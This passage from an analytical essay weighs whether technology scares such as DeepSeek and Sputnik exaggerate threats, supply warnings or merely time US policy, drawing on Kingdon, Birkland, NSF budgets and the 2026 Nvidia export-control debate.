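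The critics also disagree about how valuable winning an AI race would be. Arbel and Tokson think the advantage would be small because AI knowledge spreads quickly to competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Rendall and colleagues think the danger of falling behind may be enormous, since AI far beyond human ability could give one country a decisive advantage. They still consider racing a bad response, because the competitors might lose control of what they build. Only Arbel and Tokson, then, argue that people exaggerate the danger of falling behind.

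### Analysts who rejected the Sputnik label

Several writers denied in early 2025 that DeepSeek's release was a Sputnik moment. Roberts had pointed to chips bought before the controls and to techniques already known in the West. Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, stressed that the Soviets had built Sputnik largely without American help, while Chinese models still relied on American hardware and research. He also saw AI as a continuing contest in which no single demonstration decides much. Sebastien Laye, in The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment*, argued that DeepSeek had reproduced existing models more cheaply and that America wasn't behind.

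Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, likewise found no technical advance and thought the important change was economic. He also argued that if an American university had released the same model, people would have celebrated it without the global tumult. This suggests that much of the alarm was about China, but it doesn't show that the alarm was irrational, because the balance between two countries depends on which of them has the technology.

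Some writers who rejected the Sputnik label didn't want a calmer policy. Laye called for an "Apollo Program for AI," and Atalan warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a true Sputnik moment unless Washington invested more. Zakaria accepted the label in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* and considered the episode in some ways a bigger deal than the original, because Sputnik came from a state space program and few people thought the Soviet economy as a whole was ahead of America's, whereas DeepSeek is a private company. Ding reasons in a similar way but reaches the opposite conclusion.

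### Exaggerated compared with what?

A critic who calls a threat inflated needs some idea of the right level of concern. Kaufmann's standard is what disinterested experts would find plausible. This works well for Iraq, where the contrary evidence existed before the war, but less well for a new AI model, because many of the best-informed people have a financial stake and the facts take time to emerge. In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) collected reactions from the Council on Foreign Relations four days after the market fall. Rush Doshi described one camp that attributed DeepSeek's success to a hidden supply of chips and another that attributed it to real innovation, and cautioned that much was still unknown.

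Whether a warning came true doesn't show whether it was exaggerated. Suppose officials issue ten warnings and give each a 20 percent chance of being right. About eight should turn out to be false alarms, and those eight wouldn't be evidence of exaggeration. If the officials had called each danger certain, they would have exaggerated all ten, including the two that came true. Officials exaggerate when they state more confidence than their evidence supports. Bush did this in September 2002 when he stated as fact that Iraq possessed chemical weapons, since a Defense Intelligence Agency report then in circulation said there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling them.

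Testing whether scares usually exaggerate threats requires private estimates as well as speeches, and a fair sample of cases, but studies of threat inflation tend to start from famous exaggerations. If a broader count found that experts underestimated rivals about as often as they overestimated them, the claim would be doubtful.

Ding's argument would weaken if countries often turned a single invention into a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson concede that this has happened with stealth aircraft and with extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, but argue that those leads depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, which spread more slowly than software ideas. AI that improves itself could be another exception. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to let rivals catch up, while Rendall and colleagues think AI's growing role in writing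 AI software may already be an early stage of self-improvement.

The critique of race talk is the hardest to test because its supporters can explain either outcome. If Beijing launched a national AGI project tomorrow, hawks would say it had always intended to, and critics would say Washington had provoked it. Chinese plans and budgets from before the American alarm would be the best evidence for deciding between the two explanations.

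## The case that scares only set the timing of policy

On a third view, a scare affects when Washington acts but has little effect on what it does, whether or not the alarm was justified. The main evidence is again plans and budgets from before the alarm. Supporters of this view think officials and lobbyists had already prepared the policy, and alarm over a satellite or an AI model gave them the chance to get it adopted. The idea comes from political scientists who studied American policy on subjects such as health, transportation and natural disasters.

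### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon set out the model in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after more than 240 interviews with people involved in federal policy. He thought that noticing a problem, working out possible solutions and choosing one are separate activities that can happen in any order. In the simplest account of government, they happen in that sequence, and officials choose the best solution their staff come up with. Kingdon called the activities streams, and *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains how each one works.

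Officials could worry about many problems but have time for only a few. Their attention to a problem can rise suddenly after a dramatic event, but even a major event may not hold it for long unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds."

Proposals develop much more slowly, often over years, as congressional staff, civil servants, academics and interest groups circulate drafts and revise one another's ideas. A proposal tends to survive if it looks workable and affordable, specialists accept it, and the public and elected officials might go along with it. Many began as answers to a different problem or as ways to justify an agency's work.

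Politics has its own timetable. Elections, lobbying and politicians' sense of the national mood determine whether anyone in power has a reason to act.

A policy window opens when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists and politicians want to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention lasts months and a serious proposal takes years, so people who start drafting after the event are usually too late. Successful advocates already have a finished proposal and present it as the answer to whatever has just happened. Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand." American legislative procedure helps them because they can attach a proposal to a bill already moving through Congress.

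Kingdon's model also suggests that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only when they know a solution exists. If so, ready proposals help explain which scares last. A rival's advance may drop out of the news if nobody in Washington knows how to respond, but it could lead to months of hearings if a bill has already been drafted.

The model's flexibility is a weakness. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and acknowledges the criticism that researchers use its vocabulary without agreeing on definitions. After any new law, a historian can find a problem, an earlier proposal and some favorable politics, and call the combination a window. The model is much more informative if historians can establish which proposals were ready beforehand and which of them failed.

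### Which events change policy

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that he could test the idea. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that causes harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). He included "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will attract.

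In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and modeled how much attention each disaster received based on news coverage, deaths and damage, the area affected, how many people spoke up about the issue, and their attitude to existing policy. Disasters with more coverage and damage tended to receive more attention, but the politics of each field strongly affected what followed. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and people were already bitterly divided over nuclear power.

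A rival's new AI model resembles Three Mile Island more than an oil spill, because the harm is in the future, no particular town suffers it, and experts disagree about whether it exists. Birkland's comparison therefore gives some reason to expect AI scares to produce more hearings than laws.

DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events seldom open policy windows, while experience accumulated over several events does. Congress rewrote aviation security rules very quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Cobb and Primo (2003) pointed out that none of the issues was new to the political agenda. Debates after earlier air disasters, including the loss of Pan Am Flight 103, had left many of the ideas "on the shelf," in a phrase from Birkland's later work. A technology scare that seems to have changed nothing may likewise have helped shape the response to the next one.

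### Long calm and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied policy over decades instead of starting from events. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, holds that policies stay nearly the same for long periods and then change abruptly. Most of the time, a small community of specialists in agencies, congressional committees and interest groups controls an issue and makes minor adjustments. Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent issues at once. When they take one up, newcomers join the argument. Most of these newcomers want change, and they may overwhelm the specialists. The institutions they create often outlast the public's interest in the issue.

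To test this, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, examined yearly inflation-adjusted percentage changes in 60 categories of the federal budget from 1947 to 2003. They found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than in the bell curve that the changes would roughly follow if the government adjusted smoothly to events. Laws and budgets also moved in sharper jumps than hearings, newspaper coverage and the introduction of bills, probably because getting Congress to discuss something is easier than getting it to act, so pressure builds until it overcomes the resistance.

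A large policy response to a scare need not have a large cause. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, on which one more grain occasionally starts a landslide. Someone who sees an enormous program follow a minor event might blame panic, when demand for the program had been growing for years. Baumgartner and colleagues also report a 1995 finding by James True that domestic politics influenced American defense spending more than the breakup of the Soviet Union did.

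The budget figures can't show that scares start the jumps, though. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, concede that virtually all such tests pool the yearly changes and ignore their order. Finding the order requires a history of each case, and even then the cause may be unclear. For example, federal spending on crime doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings had all risen together, and Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which was the primary cause.

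### How to recognize a prepared policy

If scares only set the timing of policy, the text that Washington adopts after a scare should predate it, like the school-aid bill that officials drafted before Sputnik. An earlier draft is weak evidence by itself, because someone in Washington has proposed something similar to almost any law. The evidence is stronger if the wording is close and the proposal had recently stalled.

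If scares only set the timing, the policy should also fit the event loosely, because it was written for another purpose. A loose fit would help distinguish this view from the view that scares supply a needed warning. Supporters of both expect Washington to use existing proposals, but a useful warning should lead it to choose those that address the weakness the scare revealed.

If a scare only sets the timing of a policy, the policy's sponsors should be the same people who supported it before the scare. If former opponents study the event and become leading supporters, they have probably learned something from it, and the scare did more than set the timing.

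Finally, an event with no ready proposal should produce speeches and hearings but no law. Checking this requires a list of scares that didn't lead to laws, and anyone who starts from famous laws will miss them. Even a ready proposal doesn't guarantee a law. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, asks why governments never adopt some policies that have reached the agenda. According to DeLeo and colleagues, school shootings in the United States attract intense attention but rarely change the law, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

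Saying that a scare only changed the timing of a law can understate its effect. A bill with a 5 percent chance of passing in any ordinary year would take twenty years to pass on average, and would have only about a 40 percent chance of passing within ten. If a scare gets that bill through this year, then for most practical purposes the scare caused the law. The timing view is most convincing when the bill was about to pass anyway.

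### Not wasting a crisis

In November 2026, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, the head of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. US intelligence agencies allegedly considered her a Chinese spy. Jensen Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and did not think he had given her sensitive information.

People who wanted tighter chip controls quickly described the scandal as an opportunity. Scissors and Wong (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled their article *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. In *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, Sonnenfeld, Pensalwar and colleagues (2026) quoted the Democratic politician Rahm Emanuel's 2008 remark, "You never want a serious crisis to go to waste." They warned that lawmakers had only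 a few weeks before attention moved on.

That comes close to turning Kingdon's model into advice. They also wanted Congress to use those weeks to deal with Chinese copying of American models, slow adoption of AI by American businesses, and safeguards that depend on the president's discretion. These may all be serious problems, but recovering every smuggled chip would not make American businesses adopt AI faster.

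The case for tighter chip controls also predated the scandal. In April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator urged a House committee to close the loopholes. In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that members had introduced a "historic package of bills" and that the committee had "a rare legislative opportunity." If advocates can see a rare opportunity both five months before a scandal and just after it, their claims are weak evidence that one exists.

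The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reported that Congress was already considering three chip measures, and that lawmakers and advocates thought the Nvidia spy allegations made legislation more likely to pass. But MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls* noted that Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, so the politics changed in the same weeks as the scandal. Lawmakers were still weighing legislation on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). If a law passes, it will be hard to separate the scandal's effect from the election's.

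### Bargains and chip sales

An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, had almost everything Kingdon's model requires and still failed. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. According to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, it would also have revived key features of a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, reported that the Senate passed the act, but Congress dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. By January 2026, legislators had another bill ready, the AI OVERWATCH Act.

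This history suggests a rival explanation, that diplomatic bargaining and commercial interests decide export controls. A president who wants something from Beijing can offer looser controls in exchange, and companies that would lose sales under strict controls will lobby to loosen them. On this view, scares affect policy only when they don't conflict with diplomatic or business interests.

Recent evidence supports this. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress and former officials worry that President Trump negotiated the terms of export controls with China, trading security decisions for concessions or government revenue. Sonnenfeld and colleagues note that the administration arranged to take 25 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China. The former officials say that earlier administrations refused to bargain over controls in this way. If they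 are right, the explanation may fit Trump's second term well but the decades before it badly.

The bargaining explanation differs most from the timing view in what it predicts right after a scare. Under the timing view, officials who are alarmed and have a proposal ready would probably tighten controls. The bargaining explanation predicts that they will loosen controls anyway if a trade deal requires it, and that they will tighten them when talks collapse, even if nobody has learned anything new about Chinese technology.

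Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales came less than a year after the DeepSeek scare, which fits the bargaining explanation better. A defender of the timing view could answer that the policy window had closed by then, but loosening controls within weeks of a scare would be harder to explain. The November 2026 plan to restrict remote access to chips could be the reverse case, in which Washington tightens controls at the risk of losing a deal. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, welcomed the plan as overdue but asked whether Beijing would retaliate. If Washington kept the restrictions despite serious retaliation, bargaining would be a poor explanation for them.

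Kingdon's followers could count trade talks and lobbying as part of politics, and so fit either outcome into his model. But the model would then be useless for predicting export controls. It seems better to treat scares and negotiations as separate explanations and compare the dates of new rules with the dates of both.

All three main views of technology scares are compatible with quick action after an event, so a policy's content and results are usually better evidence than its date for judging between them.

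| View | Timing | Content | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scares supply a needed warning | Washington acts soon after the event on needs it had neglected | Measures address the weakness that the event revealed | Programs last, and their benefits justify the cost |
| Scares exaggerate threats | Washington acts while alarm is high, often before the facts are clear | Measures answer the feared threat and neglect better evidence available at the time | Costs exceed what that evidence justified |
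| Scares only set the timing | Washington acts if a ready proposal has political support, and otherwise only talks | Text and sponsors date from before the event, and the fit is loose | Success depends on the quality of the old proposal, whether or not the alarm was justified |

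## Did Sputnik cause the reforms that followed it?

By October 1958 the United States had a White House science adviser, a Pentagon agency for advanced research, a civilian space agency and a law that paid for science teaching and student loans. People who call for another Sputnik moment tend to credit the satellite for all four. Historians have unusually good evidence for checking that claim, because President Dwight Eisenhower's officials left minutes, budgets and memoirs covering the months before and after the launch.

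To judge whether Sputnik caused the reforms, we can ask what Washington would have done if an American satellite had gone up first. This is a more realistic comparison than a world without a Soviet satellite, because both superpowers had promised to launch one for the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a scientific program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The United States could easily have launched first. In September 1956 an Army rocket, the Jupiter-C, climbed to 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite. Its designer, Wernher von Braun, had orders not to put one in the nose cone, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024).

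### From the launch to the new laws

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, a 184-pound satellite with a radio transmitter, on October 4, 1957. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential hopes, immediately called it proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles. President Eisenhower said on October 9 that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota," according to *The President's News Conference* (1957). The next day he told his senior advisers to stand by the existing satellite program, according to minutes of the National Security Council (1957). He also ordered a review of the missile program, but Time reported that he planned no "dollars-be-damned" crash effort.

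Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog, followed on November 3. The outcry in the American press had helped persuade Soviet leaders to launch it, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007).

On November 7 Eisenhower spoke to the nation from the Oval Office and named James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. On November 25, the day Eisenhower had a mild stroke, Senate Democratic leader Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on missiles and satellites. Over six weeks, 73 expert witnesses testified, according to NASA's *60 years ago* (2017).

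The first American attempt to launch a satellite, by a Navy project called Vanguard, was then postponed. On December 5, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the publicity had had "a terrible effect" on foreign relations. The next day, the rocket blew up on its launch pad in front of the press.

The Army launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on January 31, 1958. In February the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). On April 2 Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency, and he signed the act creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on July 29. He signed the National Defense Education Act (NDEA) on September 2.

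### How frightened Americans were

Popular histories often describe Sputnik as a national trauma. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the judgment that only "hysteria" captures the mood, and compares the public's fear to the reaction to Pearl Harbor. American Heritage says the launch shocked and terrified Americans, but considers the panic largely baseless. The Globalist quotes The Times of London as saying that a "demon of inferiority" had disturbed American well-being since October 4.

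Polls from the time suggest the public was calmer. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year later at a Washington seminar, recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). In one national firm's sample, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was still at least level with the Soviet Union. Gallup found that 60 percent expected Americans to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65 percent believed the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days, more confidence than the facts justified. A separate survey by Claude Robinson, described in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, found that 95 percent had heard of Sputnik but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought.

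Some of that calm was probably ignorance. Six months before the launch, half the public had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what one was, and weeks of newspaper coverage barely changed the figure. Several of the polls also sampled only one state or a couple of cities. The reporter Samuel Lubell interviewed people in New Jersey and thought they had misgivings beneath their apparent unconcern and wanted the country to do something to catch up. A poll with fixed answers could easily miss such worry.

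Historians who doubt an immediate panic still accept that concern grew. Michael Neufeld of the Smithsonian Institution told the website Seeker that "concern was not very high at the beginning" (reposted by dannyboston, 2017). He thought Americans worried more about Little Rock, Arkansas, where nine black students were trying to attend a white high school, and that the mood darkened after Sputnik 2. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, told Wall in *Sputnik Moments* that people were worried, "and justifiably so," only after the two Soviet satellites had been followed by the Vanguard explosion.

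Launius also recalls that reporters at the October 9 press conference asked a couple of questions about Sputnik and moved on to Little Rock. But in the transcript, thirteen of the first seventeen reporters to speak asked about satellites or missiles, and two asked about Little Rock. The press was alarmed within days, whether or not the public was.

Yanek Mieczkowski's explanation fits this evidence well. He argues that "elite voices," mainly politicians and journalists, produced the crisis, some because they believed in it and others because it made Eisenhower vulnerable. Not all of the press joined in. An October 8 editorial, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Space* (2007), accused most American spokesmen of being "at their juvenile worst." But officials seem to have mistaken the amount of news coverage for public opinion. Michael concluded that any trauma was in Washington. Even Eisenhower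 told his advisers on November 7 that he had just received information that fear had pervaded the population.

The reforms therefore depended on the mood in Washington. To act, Congress only had to believe that voters were watching, even if the public was not terrified.

### What Eisenhower knew and what he gave up

Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet since 1956, and their pictures showed him that the Soviets were still in the early stages of testing long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. The Soviets were at most a few months ahead, and American bombers could still destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation for an attack. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, advised Eisenhower to tell the public about the flights, but he refused because he didn't want to put them at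 risk. As with Iraq, secrecy made a threat look larger, although this time the president was trying to calm the public.

Eisenhower also saw an advantage in Sputnik. The United States was developing its own reconnaissance satellites, and nobody knew whether other countries would accept foreign satellites overhead. When Sputnik crossed almost every nation without protest, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told the National Security Council that the Soviets had proved "very helpful." Only a few dozen people knew about the American spy satellite, according to PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America*. Eisenhower could hardly mention it to reporters, and he told them that useful pictures from space were a long way off.

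Insiders still learned from the launch that the Soviets were better at long-range rockets than the government had believed, as Quarles admitted. The satellite itself came only about a month early, since American intelligence had estimated in November 1956 that the Soviets could orbit one any time after November 1957. By the definition used for DeepSeek, Sputnik was a small strategic shock inside the White House and a much larger scare outside it.

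Eisenhower thought the reaction was excessive, partly because of its cost. He believed American security rested on a sound economy, and that a country that armed without limit might become the kind of garrison state it was trying to resist. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, gave him another reason when he warned against drawing all of American science into a race to do everything before the Russians.

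The president still approved more defense spending. The budget rose by about $2 billion as a result of Sputnik, claims of a missile gap and the Gaither report, which he had commissioned in April and which recommended an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year. He had told his defense secretary and Killian that he did not want to spend money because of public pressure. The increase is the best evidence in this episode that scares exaggerate threats, since the man who approved it believed it was unnecessary and had photographs to support him. It probably would have been smaller without the launch, because the Gaither committee would still have asked for more missiles but fewer people would have listened.

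Robert Divine argues in *The Sputnik Challenge* that events proved Eisenhower right to refuse hasty measures, but that he failed at "convincing the American people that all was well in the world." That criticism seems a little hard on a president who could not show the public his evidence. But Eisenhower made things worse by promising a satellite launch for December, which ended in an explosion.

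### Satellites, missiles and ARPA

The United States would have launched a satellite without Sputnik. Eisenhower had approved the project in 1955 at $22 million, and by about a year before Sputnik he had raised the sum to $110 million. The official plan called for a small satellite in the spring of 1958, and the Navy's Vanguard did reach orbit on March 17, only about six weeks after the Army's Explorer 1. The scare changed the Army's role. Without it, von Braun's Army team might have gone on waiting while the Navy finished its new rocket.

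Washington was also already building missiles. Spending on them rose from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, but the programs overlapped. The Air Force and the Army had rival intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, and the Air Force was also developing two different intercontinental missiles. Eisenhower told reporters on October 9 that he wanted to save the cost of such duplication, and that a committee of experts was already comparing two of the designs but didn't yet have the facts to choose. The complaint that interservice rivalry wasted money therefore did not originate with Sputnik, though critics took it up after the launch to explain why the Soviets had won.

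ARPA was one answer to that complaint. Neil McElroy, who became defense secretary the week after the launch, put all military space projects under it. No one proposed such an agency at the National Security Council meeting of October 10, and Time reported that month that the administration would leave the services' missile programs as they were. By February, Johnson had held his hearings and senators had introduced two bills to take space programs away from the Pentagon, one by giving them to the Atomic Energy Commission and the other by creating a Department of Science and Technology. *Eisenhower for Our Time* presents McElroy's decision as a response to these moves in Congress.

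ARPA therefore owed more to the scare than to any existing plan. Without the launch, the Pentagon would probably still have centralized its space work at some point, since the president disliked duplicate spending and reconnaissance satellites were on the way. It is less clear that it would have created an agency with broad freedom to pursue advanced research. Pentagon staff papers from the summer of 1957 would help settle this. If they showed that officials had already argued for a central research agency and lost, the view that Sputnik only changed the timing would be much more credible.

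Sputnik's effect on the science adviser's post is easier to judge. A Science Advisory Committee already existed in the Office of Defense Mobilization, and its October meeting with Eisenhower had been scheduled before the launch. At that meeting, the physicist Isidor Rabi suggested a presidential science adviser, and Eisenhower liked the idea. Killian had already led a committee whose report pushed the government into an all-out missile effort. The launch led Eisenhower to give an existing group of scientists an office in the White House and regular access to him. Some president would probably have done this eventually, because it needed no law and little money. But it mattered that Eisenhower did it in November 1957, because Killian's committee then changed his mind about NASA.

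### Why NASA depended on the launch

Eisenhower did not want a civilian space agency at first. On February 4, 1958, he told Republican leaders in Congress that space should stay with the Defense Department because the main American interest in space would be military for some years. When one senator favored sending a probe to the moon, Eisenhower answered that he would "rather have a good Redstone," an Army rocket, "than hit the moon."

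Killian and his colleagues disagreed. They wanted a separate agency for civilian work and picked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a small federal body that had studied flight since 1915. It had long worked well with the military, which made quarrels with the Pentagon less likely. Killian recommended on March 5 that NACA become the core of NASA, and Eisenhower accepted. He still worried that NASA and ARPA would duplicate each other's work. He also opposed a council to advise the president on space, but Johnson insisted on it, and Eisenhower gave in to speed up the bill. Both houses passed the final version unanimously.

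This history does little to support the timing view. NACA supplied the laboratories and staff, and its general counsel, Paul Dembling, drafted much of the bill, according to NASA (1998), but he did so during the crisis. The most important supporters also changed their positions. Eisenhower changed his within weeks. In January, Johnson told fellow Democrats that whoever won the space race would have "total control over the earth," but by NASA's account the hearings later led him to see space as a place for science and commerce rather than a battlefield.

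Whether the scare warned these politicians of something important is a separate question. The launch revealed that Washington had given its satellite low priority, and NASA corrected that. But Eisenhower already knew about the low priority, because he had chosen it. He had not expected the world to care so much. Within two weeks of the launch, the U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance. If prestige among allies matters a good deal, NASA was a reasonable response to new information. Otherwise, the historian Walter McDougall, quoted in Begley's *The Real Sputnik Story* (2007), has a point when he warns against another "ill-conceived spasmodic reaction" to a humiliation that poses no immediate threat.

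If Vanguard had gone up first and a Soviet satellite had followed a few months later, scientists would still have wanted more satellites, and some agency would have had to run them after the Geophysical Year ended. NACA might have grown into the job, or the Pentagon might have kept it, as Eisenhower preferred. But a separate agency with presidential backing by the summer of 1958 seems very unlikely. NACA's plans from before October 1957 would be the best test of this. The recollections that NASA published in 1998 are weaker evidence, because the participants gave them in 1992, more than thirty years later and with the benefit of hindsight.

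### A school bill with a new name

The education act is the best case for the timing view. In each of the three previous Congresses, the Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education that then died in the House. Stewart McClure, clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, reminded his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, of this in a memo and suggested that a school bill might pass if they called it a defense bill. Time.Graphics' *National Defense Education Act* (2025) copies this account from the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*, which dates the memo to the day of the launch. News of Sputnik reached Washington only late that day, so McClure may have written the memo slightly later. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center more cautiously places the suggestion after the launch, and adds that Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, also of Alabama,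 gave the bill its new name.

A former aide told WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott had gone to Congress to create college scholarships, because he wanted others to have an easier time getting an education than he had. He had held hearings on education and repeatedly introduced bills, without success. According to The Portobello Bookshop's summary of *More Than Science and Sputnik*, Wayne Urban's history of the act, earlier historians had already shown that scientists were pressing for better science and mathematics teaching long before Sputnik, and Urban went further by tracing the act to the ambitions of Elliott and Hill.

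The White House had been moving in the same direction. Eisenhower had asked for money to build classrooms, but amendments on desegregation had complicated those bills, and after Little Rock they had almost no chance. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to shift their focus to teaching mathematics and science. Folsom presented the plan to the cabinet after Sputnik. Eisenhower sent the four-year, $1.6 billion plan to Congress on January 27, 1958, and by then he worried mainly that Congress would do too much.

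The act's contents also had only a loose connection to Sputnik, as the timing view would predict. As Quarles told the president, von Braun's rocket could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The United States came second because it had decided to keep the satellite separate from military missiles, not because it lacked engineers. Yet 69 percent of the people in Robinson's survey blamed science education for the country's lag in missiles. The act also paid for teaching modern foreign languages, which had even less to do with rockets. A defender of the act could answer that Soviet success had revealed a long-term threat from a country that was training engineers seriously. That may be true, but people could have recognized that threat without Sputnik.

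Still, the launch probably did more than speed up the reforms. The House had killed school aid in three consecutive Congresses, and nothing else in the winter of 1957–58 made it more willing to pass such a bill. The Little Rock desegregation crisis had made it less willing. The final act also differed from its sponsors' earlier proposals. Eisenhower's version included 10,000 federal scholarships a year, and the Senate wanted 23,000. The House replaced them with $120 million for low-interest student loans, and the final act followed the House. One sponsor, who had come to Washington to create scholarships, had his name on a law without them. Eisenhower had never been comfortable with the scholarships and was not disappointed.

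The evidence doesn't support a firm conclusion, but a smaller program for science teachers looks likely within a few years even without Sputnik, because the administration, Hill and Elliott all wanted one. Federal student loans on this scale look much less certain. Folsom's drafts from before October 4 would reduce the uncertainty if they survive with cost estimates, because they would show how large a program he had in mind. Comparing House votes on the earlier school bills with those on the 1958 act would also help by showing how many members switched, and their letters and speeches might explain why.

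### Science budgets before and after

Congress set up the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to support basic research and science education, but gave it very little money for some years. The president asked for $14 million for its first full year. The House voted $300,000, and the NSF got $3.5 million after talks with the Senate, as Physics Today reported. The table gives later figures in millions of dollars. Requests and appropriations come from NSF records, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation*. The last column shows what the NSF committed to grants and expenses, excluding money for the Geophysical Year.

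| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 14 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1953 | 15 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 1954 | 15 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 1955 | 14 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 1956 | 31 | 53 | 16.0 |
| 1957 | 41 | 40 | 38.6 |
| 1958 | 65 | 52 | 49.5 |
| 1959 | 140 | 138 | 132.9 |
| 1960 | 160 | 153 | 158.6 |

Fiscal years then began in July, so fiscal 1957 ended three months before Sputnik, and fiscal 1958 included months before and after the launch. The unusual appropriation of $53 million for 1956 probably includes a large sum for the Geophysical Year. The National Science Foundation's *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1958* (1958) lists $17.3 million of Geophysical Year money as still unspent when fiscal 1958 began. The last column therefore shows the trend better.

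Commitments rose 2.4-fold in fiscal 1957, before Sputnik was launched, and 2.7-fold in fiscal 1959, the first full fiscal year after the launch. Citing only the second increase therefore overstates Sputnik's effect.

How much of the increase to credit to Sputnik depends on how the foundation's commitments would have grown without it. Between fiscal 1953 and 1957 they grew by about 72 percent a year. At that rate they would have reached $114 million in 1959, which would mean Sputnik added only about $19 million. But budgets that start near zero rarely keep growing that fast. If commitments had instead kept rising by the same dollar amount each year, about $8.6 million, they would have reached only $56 million, and Sputnik's contribution would be about $77 million. The actual contribution was probably between these two estimates and closer to $77 million, because growth had already slowed to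 28 percent in fiscal 1958.

Most of the new money went to programs the foundation already ran. Spending on teacher-training institutes rose from $12.2 million to $33.2 million, and graduate fellowships rose from $5.6 million to $13.1 million, according to the 1958 report and the National Science Foundation's *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1959* (1959). Grants for basic research more than doubled, and work on improving science courses grew about sevenfold from a very small base. This pattern fits the view that scares supply a needed warning, since scientists had asked for these programs and Congress had been slow to pay for them. It fits the timing view about equally well. If officials drafted a fiscal 1959 budget before October 1957, it would show how much of the $140 million request they had planned to make anyway.

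A year after the launch, Alan Waterman, director of the National Science Foundation, already feared that the country was becoming complacent again. His *Director's Statement* (1958) contrasted the public's reaction to the first Sputnik with its reaction to the third, in May 1958. His fear proved excessive for his own agency, whose yearly commitments passed $500 million in fiscal 1968, ten times the 1958 level.

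## Did export controls follow scares before 2025?

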